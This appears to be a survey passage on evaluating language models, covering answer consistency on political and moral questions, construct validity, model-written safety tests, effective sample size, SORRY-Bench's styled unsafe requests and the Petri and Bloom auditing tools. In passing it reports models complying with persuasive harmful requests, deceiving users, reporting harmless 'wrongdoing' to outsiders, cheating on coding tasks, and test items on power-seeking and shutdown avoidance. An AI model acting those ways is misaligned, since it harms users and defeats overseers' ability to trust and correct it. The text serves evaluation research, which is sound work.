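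New problems can reveal that a model has learned the solution steps of particular problems. Knowing that the toy problem calls for three subtractions helps with every instance of its template, but is much less useful for a new problem about share prices. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did as well on GSM-Symbolic as on the 100 original questions, but lost 6 points on GSM1k. This comparison is only suggestive because the score on the 100 original questions has a standard error of about 4 points. New problems also make a test broader, since each one adds a new situation and often a new sequence of steps.

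Hard edits can reveal whether a model checks that a method applies before using it. The evaluator knows in advance which answer the old method would give and can count how often it appears. A newly written problem usually has no close match in the training data, so no particular wrong method is likely, and the evaluator may not be able to tell what caused a wrong answer. Hard edits are chosen because the obvious method fails, so they don't represent the problems users typically bring and are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating average accuracy.

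## Different questions about the same value

Questions about politics or morality have no correct answer, unlike mathematics problems, so evaluators have a harder time telling whether two such questions measure the same thing. Two 2024 studies examined how a model's answers change when an evaluator rewords a question of this kind, replaces it with a related one or asks for a written argument instead of a choice. One found the answers unstable, and the other found them about as consistent as people's.

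Coverage of a value is how many of its aspects the questions address. A test of attitudes to euthanasia, for example, could include questions about whether it is moral, whether it should be legal and whether people would misuse it.

### A political questionnaire with and without forced answers

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studies the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, and there is no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Of the 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts that pushed the model to pick one of the four options.

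Without that push, none of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested picked an option for more than 76% of the propositions, and four never picked one. In a sample of 100 responses that picked no option, 95 stressed that the model cannot express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were refusals. Stronger pressure had uneven effects. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. GPT-4 rarely chose an option under any of the prompts.

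Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 because these models chose an answer most often. They changed only the instruction template, which is the question placed before each proposition. When the prompt asked how Mistral "perceives" the propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0, further left, and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5, less libertarian. For each model, the two positions furthest apart were further from each other than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the test's own 2020 chart. Across ten templates, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every template.

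Röttger and colleagues then asked the two models to write something, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each proposition. GPT-4 classified the stances and matched human labels in 199 of 200 cases. The majority answer changed from agreement in the multiple-choice form to disagreement in the written form on 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, and never changed in the opposite direction. This suggests that the changes weren't random, and that the multiple-choice form made the models more likely to agree or the written form made them more likely to disagree.

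### Varying the question as well as the wording

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) measured how consistently models answer across rewordings of a question, related questions on a topic, multiple-choice and open-ended forms, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. GPT-4 wrote the topics, questions, rewordings and translations. The topics included uncontroversial ones for comparison, such as Thanksgiving and national parks.

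The dataset has 8,005 questions on 335 topics, counting every rewording and translation. Without these, it has about 760 distinct questions on 180 topics, or roughly four per topic, so it covers only a few aspects of each.

The topic of euthanasia has five questions. Moore and colleagues code every answer as supporting or opposing the topic, so the last column shows how they would presumably code a "yes".

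| Question | What it asks for | "Yes" counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Is euthanasia morally acceptable? | A moral judgement | Support |
| Should it be legal? | A view on the law | Support |
| Should people have the right to decide when and how they die? | A view on personal rights | Support |
| Could people misuse it if it were legal? | A prediction | Opposition |
| Could legalising it lead to involuntary euthanasia? | A prediction | Opposition |

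One rewording of the moral question is "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" Two of the researchers read 657 English wordings on controversial topics and removed only three for changing the meaning. In the other languages, annotators judged that all the wordings of a question had the same meaning in only 69% of cases, so the results on rewording are less reliable there.

### A scale for disagreement

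Moore and colleagues represent each answer as a distribution, a pair of probabilities for support and opposition. A model's pair comes from the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. A person's pair is always (1, 0) or (0, 1), because people could only answer yes or no.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are. It compares each of them with their midpoint M:

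M = (P + Q)/2

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P, M) + ½ D(Q, M)

D(P, M) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c)/M(c)), summed over the possible answers c

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. To compare more than two answers, Moore and colleagues find the distribution with the lowest average divergence from all the answers. The inconsistency score is the average distance of the answers from that distribution.

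Suppose a model answers that euthanasia is moral and that people have a right to choose it, but that it should not be legal. Written as (support, opposition), the answers are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their central distribution is about 77% support and 23% opposition. The two supporting answers are each 0.30 from the centre and the opposing answer is 0.63 from it, so the average distance is 0.41.

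With one supporting answer, (1, 0), and one opposing answer, (0, 1), the centre is (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint between the supporting answer and the centre is (0.75, 0.25). The supporting answer's divergence from this midpoint is ln(1/0.75), or 0.288, and the centre's is 0.144. The average of the two is 0.216, which has a square root of 0.46. The opposing answer is equally far from the centre, so a complete flip scores 0.46. The two answers would be 0.83 apart if compared directly, but the score is lower because each is compared with the centre halfway between them.

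The table uses the square-root version of the formula with natural logarithms, which the software library SciPy calculates. The formula printed in the paper has no square root, but the maximum scores that Moore and colleagues give, about 0.46 for two possible answers and 0.56 for three, match the version used here.

| Supporting answers | Opposing answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
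| 4 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

The score also depends on the model's confidence. A model that assigns a 60% probability to support under one wording and 40% under another scores only 0.07, even though its more likely answer changes. A person whose answer changed would score 0.46.

### Results at the four levels

Models with at least 34 billion parameters were at least as consistent as people across rewordings and related questions. On controversial US topics in English, Llama 3 averaged 0.19 across related questions, compared with 0.29 for people, where a lower score means more consistent answers. The human score is slightly higher than one dissenting answer in five would produce.

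The comparison with people is rough. Of the 165 participants, 84 answered related questions on one topic each, or about three people for each of the 28 topics. The other 81 answered rewordings. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no answers probably overstate how inconsistent people are. The gap between models and people narrowed when they counted only a model's most likely answer.

The two studies also count disagreement differently, which helps explain why Moore and colleagues were more positive than Röttger and colleagues. If one wording out of ten changes the answer, Röttger and colleagues count a contradiction, but the same answers would score only 0.11 on Moore and colleagues' scale, about a quarter of its maximum. The studies also tested different models. Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5, while Moore and colleagues excluded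 most small models because those models couldn't answer multiple-choice questions properly.

Most models, with the exception of Llama 2, were somewhat less consistent when they wrote arguments than when they chose an option. Across related questions, the Chinese model Yi was 27% more consistent in the multiple-choice form, and a Japanese model from Stability AI was 57% more consistent. The open-ended prompt asked for arguments about the question rather than an opinion, and Llama 3 then labelled each text by the answer it favoured. A balanced text could have received either label, which may explain part of the difference.

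Every model, including Yi, was most consistent on US topics in English. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that, in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, an effect that an evaluator who tested only in English would miss.

### Controversial topics and fine-tuning

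Models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent across related questions, while GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. Among the controversial topics, Llama 3 scored about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights. Lower scores mean more consistent answers. People also answered consistently on women's rights and inconsistently on euthanasia.

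Models that tend to answer yes could produce a similar pattern. "Yes" means support in 94% of the questions on uncontroversial US topics, compared with 65% on controversial ones. A model that always said yes would score 0 on women's rights, where every "yes" means support, and 0.44 on euthanasia, which is close to Llama 3's scores. But it would score 0.46 on sex education, where two of the four questions are worded against it, and sex education was one of the most consistent topics. Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics when questions were reworded, which keeps the meaning of "yes" fixed. A tendency to say yes therefore cannot explain the whole difference, but evaluators should still balance the direction of the questions within each topic.

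Base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions and act as assistants, were more consistent across related questions than their fine-tuned versions. The base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12, compared with 0.19 after fine-tuning, where a lower score means more consistent. Base models were also about equally consistent on every topic, whereas the consistency of fine-tuned models, like that of people, varied by topic. The paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other on which version of Llama 3 was more consistent across rewordings.

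The base models' greater consistency doesn't show that they held firmer views. A model that put the probability of support near 50% on every question would score close to zero without favouring either side. Constant indecision and a constant opinion can produce the same score, so an evaluator should report the average level of support alongside it.

### Unstable answers or different properties

A person could believe that euthanasia is moral, that people have a right to it and that it should be legal, while accepting that some people would misuse the law and that it could lead to involuntary euthanasia. This person would answer yes to all five questions and score 0.44, the highest possible score for five yes-or-no answers. The view is coherent, but the score counts the two predictions as opposition to euthanasia. Someone answering at random could get the same score.

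Moore and colleagues expected less agreement across related questions than across rewordings, because a person can oppose euthanasia morally without wanting it to be illegal. They also removed some questions that didn't fit their topic, such as a women's rights question on whether the respondent's country protects those rights adequately, which is about current conditions as well as values. But they kept the two predictions about euthanasia. These decisions affect which topics appear inconsistent.

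Rewording each question several times can help show whether a model answers two questions differently because the questions differ or because its answers are unstable. Suppose a model calls euthanasia moral in all five wordings of the moral question and opposes legalising it in all five wordings of the legal one. Its answers are stable, so they differ because the questions do. If it instead supports euthanasia in three wordings of each question and opposes it in the other two, its answers to both are unstable and provide no evidence that it separates morality from law.

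A stable difference could still have a cause other than a distinction between moral and legal approval. For example, the word "legalised" might trigger caution that developers trained into the model. To rule this out, the evaluator needs to ask more questions about both kinds of approval, in more than one form.

Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about the property the test is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and described several of its components. Content validity, which is close to coverage, means that the tasks represent all the important aspects of a property. Convergent validity means that the scores agree with those from other tests of similar properties, and discriminant validity means that they differ from those from tests of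 other properties.

With a team of 29 experts, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. In about 61% of them, the property to be measured was defined as a combination of several abilities or traits. The reviewers recommend measuring each part separately. For euthanasia, this would mean writing several questions each about morality, the law and risks, and reporting a score for each topic. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended property, and 35% compared their benchmark with others for similar properties.

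A score for moral approval of euthanasia has convergent evidence if the model expresses similar approval in yes-or-no answers, advice to a fictional patient's family and essays on the ethics of euthanasia. It has discriminant evidence if it correlates less with the legal approval score, or with the model's tendency to say yes on unrelated topics. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing the results. If multiple-choice scores for moral approval agree closely with those for legal approval but not with moral approval in essays, the scores probably reflect the format more than the attitude.

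*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass Test partly by citing David Rozado's finding that models' political biases point in the same direction across different questionnaires. This is convergent evidence, and it fits with Röttger and colleagues' study, in which the models stayed in one quarter of the test's chart. But if the questionnaires all force a choice between fixed options, their agreement might come from that shared method. Agreement between the questionnaires and the models' free writing would be stronger evidence.

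Unstable answers also limit how much two tests can agree. If an evaluator gives both tests to many models, the expected correlation between the scores is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Here, reliability is the correlation between scores from two equivalent versions of a test, such as two sets of rewordings. With reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, two tests of exactly the same attitude would correlate at only 0.72. An evaluator who observed 0.72 and ignored reliability might wrongly conclude that the tests measured partly different things. The formula assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated, and a tendency to answer yes on both tests would violate that assumption.

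Two studies from 2026 build such checks into their designs. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) scores people and models on ten basic values, such as security and achievement, first with a questionnaire and then through choices in everyday scenarios. It then correlates the two sets of scores for each respondent. To check the reliability of people's answers, it repeats five scenarios with the options in a different order. With only ten pairs of scores, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so a result for a single model would be very uncertain.

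In *STONIC* (2026), the evaluator first establishes reliability and coverage, then tests whether a model's answers to an item in one form predict its choices on the same item in another. The evaluator decides whether to combine the forms into one score only after these checks. Both forms use the same items so that the effect of changing the format isn't confused with the effect of changing the question.

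Running more queries does not replace these checks. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested 106 models with a full set of value questions in various contexts, using about 31.8 million queries, but even that many queries leave an aspect of a value untested if none of the questions addresses it.

### Critics and newer models

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct criticism of these measurements. The study asked five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim that a model's values are closer to one country's than another's could therefore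 depend on how the evaluator listed the options.

In a second experiment, the models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Khan and colleagues tested four changes to the procedure on each of six value dimensions, and 14 of the 24 effects were statistically significant. Not all of these effects show instability. One change was to give the model the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, who might reasonably prefer different letters. Another was to have the model give its reasoning before the rating, which would count as a different test under Messing's stricter condition.

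Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few value dimensions can stand for a whole culture. They grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions and then by smaller subsets. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance. This was true for survey data from people and for answers from models told to respond as people from those countries. The result is therefore strong evidence that testing only one or two dimensions gives poor coverage, but only weak evidence that models are erratic.

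Khan and colleagues' last experiment retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. With a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" in 100% of the comparisons. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced choice produced the apparent values. However, developers may have trained the model to give a neutral answer whenever one is available, and a preference may still influence its decisions when it has to choose. The forced version is relevant if the model will rank people or countries in use, and the neutral version if users will ask for its opinion. *GYROval* (2026) lists a recent benchmark of dilemmas that still forces a choice, accepting only "Action 1" or "Action 2" as an answer.

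More recent tests of political leaning have found stable average scores. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in 20 multi-stage role-play scenarios, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). No model's average moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. Seven models leaned left. Grok leaned slightly right on average and varied nearly four times as much as most of the others. Individual answers can still change when the average is stable, as Faghih and colleagues found for reworded factual questions.

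The newest study, *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), found that individual political answers still vary with the form of the question. It used 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice prompts about whether it agreed with or supported the position, wrote a reply to the politician and wrote a comment to accompany a repost. In a detailed analysis of 2,000 cases, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters gave the same answer to at least four of the five multiple-choice prompts in 73% of cases. Its multiple-choice answer, reply and comment all took the same stance in only 48.9% of those cases.

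The model judge's errors account for some of this disagreement. People who checked its classifications found that 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments were classified correctly. If errors were independent and occurred at those rates, a perfectly consistent model would appear to agree across all three forms only about 71% of the time. Osman and colleagues also read 30 cases of disagreement, each with three stances. Of those 90 stances, 22 were weak or qualified, ten missed the post's main claim, five were refusals, and in nine the model said there was too little context. They conclude that such disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the model's underlying position is unstable.

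They found that base models weren't generally more consistent. Fine-tuning raised agreement between the multiple-choice prompts for Llama 3.1 but lowered it for Gemma 3 and slightly for Qwen2.5. All three models gave many more neutral answers after fine-tuning. With neutral and unsure answers excluded, the fine-tuned versions were at least as consistent as the base versions. This doesn't contradict Moore and colleagues' result on related questions, because the five prompts here are all about the same post. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent either, though the open models in this comparison had at most 14 billion parameters.

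Röttger and colleagues recommend making local claims about values, limited to the setting tested, instead of global ones. For euthanasia, an evaluator could report how often a model supports legalisation when users ask in English for a yes or no answer, and report its moral judgements and its written advice separately. A claim that the model "supports euthanasia" would need consistent results across all three.

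## Test questions written by models about safety-related behaviour

Evaluators now use language models to write many of their tests for flattery, power-seeking and other tendencies that matter for safety. A model can write thousands of questions in an afternoon, while a person needs a long time to write several questions, in several forms, about every part of an attitude. The number of questions is then a poor guide to coverage, because a thousand generated questions may describe a thousand situations or the same thirty with the names changed. In this section, coverage means how many distinct situations or kinds of request a test includes, out of all those in which the behaviour could appear.

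### The first large collection

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate 154 test datasets. For the simplest ones, a model wrote statements that someone with a given trait would agree or disagree with. A second model scored how well each statement fitted its intended label, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring ones. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The researchers also published maps that place questions with similar text close together, to show how varied the questions were.

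One part of the collection has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 tendencies of advanced AI, such as seeking power, seeking wealth and avoiding shutdown. People wrote roughly a third of these and models wrote the rest. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without a person double-checking it, and the power-seeking answer is to start today. The generator wrote each question in a separate request, without its earlier questions as input. Crowdworkers judged the questions one at a time, which couldn't filter out repetition because a relevant, correctly labelled question can still nearly repeat another.

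In 2024, researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI alignment research, compared the human-written and model-written questions in this part of the collection. If both sets measured the same tendencies, a model should have answered them similarly, but the share of answers that showed the tendency differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 points for Claude 3 Haiku. The difference was statistically significant for at least 14 of the 16 tendencies.

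The largest gap was in power-seeking, which Haiku showed in 25% of its answers to the human-written questions and 88% of its answers to the model-written ones. A labelling error may explain much of this gap, because the MATS researchers also found that the answer key for power-seeking was reversed. If the 88% came from the reversed key, the correct figure for two-option questions would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13.

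The researchers also compared the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the human-written and model-written questions about power-seeking formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could tell them apart 99% of the time. Layout could explain some of this, because the human-written questions always ended with "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did. The classifier may not have needed any difference in content to tell them apart.

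The researchers found better evidence of a difference in content when they tried to remove it. They generated new questions with a newer model, but the gap in answers fell to 2 or 3 points only after they told the model to write about topics taken from the human-written questions, such as the presidency and the supervision of others. The human writers and the original model had apparently covered different parts of each tendency. The human-written set isn't an obvious standard for the model-written set to match, because a model judge gave the original model-written questions an average of 8.1 out of 10 for quality and the human-written ones 7.2.

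For their final datasets, the MATS researchers left out these topics and asked for variety in other ways. The generator wrote 40 questions at a time and received instructions not to repeat itself. Each batch also had one of 15 framings, such as a historical setting or a moral dilemma. One of their measures of the result, embedding diversity entropy, shows how evenly the questions vary across the d dimensions of the embedding space. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then:

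entropy = −Σ p_i ln(p_i) / ln(d)

The entropy is 0 if the questions differ along only one direction and 1 if they differ equally along all of them. It was 1% lower on average for the new questions than for the original model-written ones, while a second measure, based on the volume the embeddings span, was 2.9% higher. Either the framings added little variety or these measures can't detect it. Neither measure accounts for the property being tested, so adding a few questions about cooking to a test of power-seeking would probably raise both without improving the test's coverage of power-seeking.

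### Effective sample size

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions that form 50 groups of 20, and each group is one situation in 20 versions. Let ρ be the correlation between a model's scores on two questions from the same group. It is 1 if the model responds the same way to every version of a situation, and 0 if two versions are no more alike than two questions from different groups. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a correction for such groups, which *GYROval* applies to language models. For n questions in groups of m:

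effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 questions give as much information about the average score as about 95 independent questions (1,000/(1 + 19 × 0.5)). If the model shows the tendency in 30% of its answers, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if the groups are ignored. The same formula applies to the earlier variance example, where 200 items in ten wordings each gave about as much information as 270 independent items.

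| Groups | Questions per group | Total questions | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 345 | 95 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 408 | 98 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 909 | 667 |

With 50 groups and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 100 (the number of groups divided by ρ), however many versions are added to each group. Writing new situations raises this limit because each one adds a group.

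Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the prompts in safety benchmarks often come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. If results within groups of 25 prompts have a correlation of even 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Grouping also makes it more likely that a model with occasional failures will show none in the test, because its failures may be concentrated in a few situations that the test left out.

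The formula is harder to apply to generated questions than to passages in a reading test, because nobody has labelled the groups. An evaluator has to find them by reading or by clustering embeddings, and will count too many situations if they split one group into two. The correlation also depends on the model being tested, so the same set of questions can have different effective sizes for different models. With few groups, the usual clustered standard errors are too small, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum.

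As with generalized accuracy, the figure of 95 applies when the 50 situations represent a larger population of situations. People who say that a model "seeks power" are normally making a claim about that larger population.

### A grid of request types and styles

An evaluator can choose groups of test questions in advance instead of looking for them afterwards. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) did this in *SORRY-Bench* for unsafe requests, which a model is supposed to refuse. They listed 44 types of request, collected ten of each, and rewrote all 440 in 20 styles, which added 8,800 prompts.

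To make the list, Xie and colleagues combined the categories of ten earlier datasets and split up broad ones such as "illegal activities". GPT-4 sorted the existing requests into the new categories, and four of the researchers read the requests that didn't fit and changed the list to include them. They repeated this until all four agreed that the list was finished. The sorting also showed that the earlier datasets covered the categories unevenly. Together they had about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm, so fraud counted about three times as much in a model's average score. The researchers wrote new requests for the categories that had too few.

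The 20 styles include slang, misspellings, persuasion, encoded text and other languages. Every request appears in every style, so evaluators can compare styles while keeping the request itself the same. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests. Phrasing them as questions raised this by only 2 percentage points, while the persuasive versions raised it to between 82% and 95%. A benchmark with only plain commands would have greatly underestimated how often the model complies with a determined user.

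Encoding the text lowered compliance in most of the eight models tested this way, mainly because the models couldn't decode it. The scoring counts a nonsensical reply as a refusal, so the low compliance rates don't show that the models were cautious. The grader was a small model trained on human labels, and its labels agreed well with those people gave (Cohen's kappa of 0.81).

The full grid has 9,240 prompts but only 440 different requests, ten for each type. If a model complies with about half the requests of one type, the standard error is 16 points, too large to distinguish most pairs of models on that type. Because the types are equally represented, each makes up 1/44 of the overall score, however common or harmful it is. Five of the types are requests for advice that a model may not be qualified to give, including legal advice, which most models provide. A model that gave all this advice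 and refused everything else would have a compliance rate of 11%. Xie and colleagues expect users to select the types that concern them, which makes the detailed list of types more useful than the overall score.

### From a seed to a conversation

SORRY-Bench scores the reply to a single message. Some tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, may only show in a longer exchange where the model has tools and a task to finish. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, generates such exchanges in four steps:

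1. A researcher writes a seed, a short instruction in ordinary language about the situation and behaviour to test.
2. A model called the auditor makes a plan, writes the standing instructions for the model under test and plays the user.
3. When the tested model uses a tool, such as an email account, the auditor invents the result. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.
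4. A judge model scores the transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with or praise of the user).

One of Petri's built-in seeds is a single paragraph about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor uses it to invent the user and conduct the whole conversation, which can run to 30 turns by default. All of those turns together count as one test. Kaur argues that when a tester adapts each probe to the last reply, the independent unit is the whole series of probes, and that only a fresh start without shared information counts as another trial.

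The first release of Petri had 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. The developers draw a broad list of ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They drop redundant or unclear seeds, try the rest on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts. In the published comparison, two auditors each ran every seed once per model and three judges scored every transcript, which gave each model six scores per seed, or 1,086 in total. If the correlation between scores from the same seed were 0.5, those 1,086 scores would be about as informative as 310 independent scores.

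Researchers can also vary one seed systematically to learn what triggers a behaviour. Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, let them come across evidence of wrongdoing, and measured how often they tried to report it to outsiders. They tried less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders weren't involved. Some models tried to report wrongdoing that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. If the test had included only serious wrongdoing, an evaluator could have concluded that the models were weighing the harm.

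Petri needs a person to write each seed. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for tests of a single behaviour. It starts from a description of the behaviour, such as "validating a user's delusional beliefs", and any example transcripts the researcher has. A model first writes an account of the behaviour and how it might arise, then drafts scenarios, each with a situation, a user and instructions for the tested model. Next, a model acts out each scenario, and a judge scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7.

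Bloom has a setting for the proportion of scenarios that are distinct. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten base scenarios in five versions each. If scores within each group of five had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tests would provide about as much information as 17 independent tests. The true correlation may be higher, because Gupta and colleagues found that scores varied much between versions only for base scenarios with average scores in the middle of the range. Those with very high or very low averages got similar scores in all five versions.

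Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software. In the combined tool, Bloom writes the seeds and Petri conducts the conversations. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* recommends Petri for testing a particular scenario and Bloom for exploring one kind of behaviour in depth.

### Repeatability and agreement with people

Gupta and colleagues generated three sets of 100 conversations for each of 16 models and four behaviours, and the elicitation rate usually changed little between sets. This is good evidence that Bloom's results are repeatable, but weaker evidence of coverage. The same model wrote all three sets from the same description, so any situation it tends to overlook could be missing from all of them.

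They also tested whether Bloom could detect tendencies they knew were present. They instructed models to behave in one of ten odd ways, such as becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model already promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. However, a model that follows such an instruction will probably show the behaviour in most scenarios, so this test gives little evidence of whether Bloom can detect tendencies that appear only in rare situations.

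To test models as judges, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (95% interval roughly 0.75 to 0.92). They had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which may have favoured these models in the comparison.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), a paper from an outside group, reports a similar figure. The group assembled 904 scenarios on 37 behaviours with the help of Bloom and Petri, and people reviewed every machine-written one. On 50 transcripts, the model judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score. But when people and the judge marked which of the listed faults a transcript showed, their choices hardly overlapped (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). The judge's scores are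 therefore better evidence that something went wrong than of which behaviour was responsible.

Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others. If that holds in general, results on a few behaviours would be a good guide to the rest, and leaving some out would matter less. But the same judge scored all 37 behaviours, and a judge that favoured a certain style of answer could produce the same pattern. Campbell and Fiske's design addresses this problem by measuring each trait with several methods. Self-preservation was also an exception. Its scores tended to correlate negatively with the others, so testing only the other behaviours would not have shown how models did on it.

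### The generator's habits

The choice of model to write the questions can change what a test measures. Gupta and colleagues had four models write scenarios for a test of political bias from the same description. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions asking for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Nearly all of GPT-5's questions were politically neutral, and Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the other models did. None of the setups they tried produced many questions about culture.

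A set of questions from GPT-5 alone would contain few charged questions that might expose a bias, and asking it for ten times as many would probably not help. All the questions share a generator, just as they might share an instruction template, so an evaluator can reduce the generator's effect by dividing the questions among several models. The choice of model to play the user in the scenarios also affects the results. When GPT-5 played the user, the model instructed to become more cheerful scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points when other models played the user.

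Rewarding a generator for making another model fail can further narrow the range of messages it writes. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) trained models this way, and each tended to settle on one successful pattern. In one task, the messages accused the tested model of having just given a wrong answer, which worked 51.6% of the time. Thousands of such messages would give a precise measurement of only one weakness. Training several generators on different examples produced different patterns, though some rarely worked.

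Filtering for quality may also reduce variety. In *YourBench* (2025), which generates questions from documents, o3-mini wrote some of the most consistently valid questions but kept to routine ones, while Qwen2.5 32B covered a wider range with slightly more faulty questions. Human reviewers don't necessarily notice a lack of variety. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a benchmark of 1,072 scenarios, 960 of them generated by a program, two annotators rated 160 scenarios for correct labels, realism and suitable tools. They agreed on whether a scenario passed in 92% of cases. They did not rate whether the scenarios, about 60 for each of 16 kinds of risk, differed from one another.

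Generated conversations also differ from real ones in ways that a tested model may detect. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied Petri's tests of whether models cheat on programming tasks. They measured realism with a win rate that is higher when tests are harder to tell from real use. This win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tool definitions and code, and the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. Imitating users' messages more closely may not be enough to make tests realistic. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a generator whose single messages were hard to distinguish from real ones did not make Petri's longer conversations about sycophancy more realistic.

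### What a list leaves out

A test built from a list of categories covers only those categories, even if each one has plenty of varied questions. Xie and colleagues checked for missing categories, but they could only find types of request that already appeared in one of the ten earlier datasets. Petri's developers added 70 seeds to widen the range of the original 111, including some on collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics.

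A model's scores also depend on the mix of seeds. Suppose 10 of Petri's 181 seeds give a model a reason to deceive the user, and it does so in half of them. Its overall deception rate is 2.8%. With 40 such seeds, the rate would be 11%. Anthropic calls the frequency of such seeds "largely arbitrary" and advises readers to compare models with each other instead of interpreting the scores in absolute terms. But if one model deceives users mainly about money and another mainly about its own mistakes, which one looks worse also depends on the mix of seeds.

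Evaluators can find some gaps in their tests by starting from what developers claim about a model's behaviour. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) takes these claims from developers' own documentation, matches existing test prompts to each claim, and generates variations of the prompts. SORRY-Bench and similar benchmarks are organised by categories of harm instead, so a high score on them doesn't establish that anyone has tested a particular claim. Matching prompts to claims can show that a documented behaviour has no test, but it can't reveal a behaviour that is missing from both the documentation and the benchmark.

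## Replaying real conversations before a model is released

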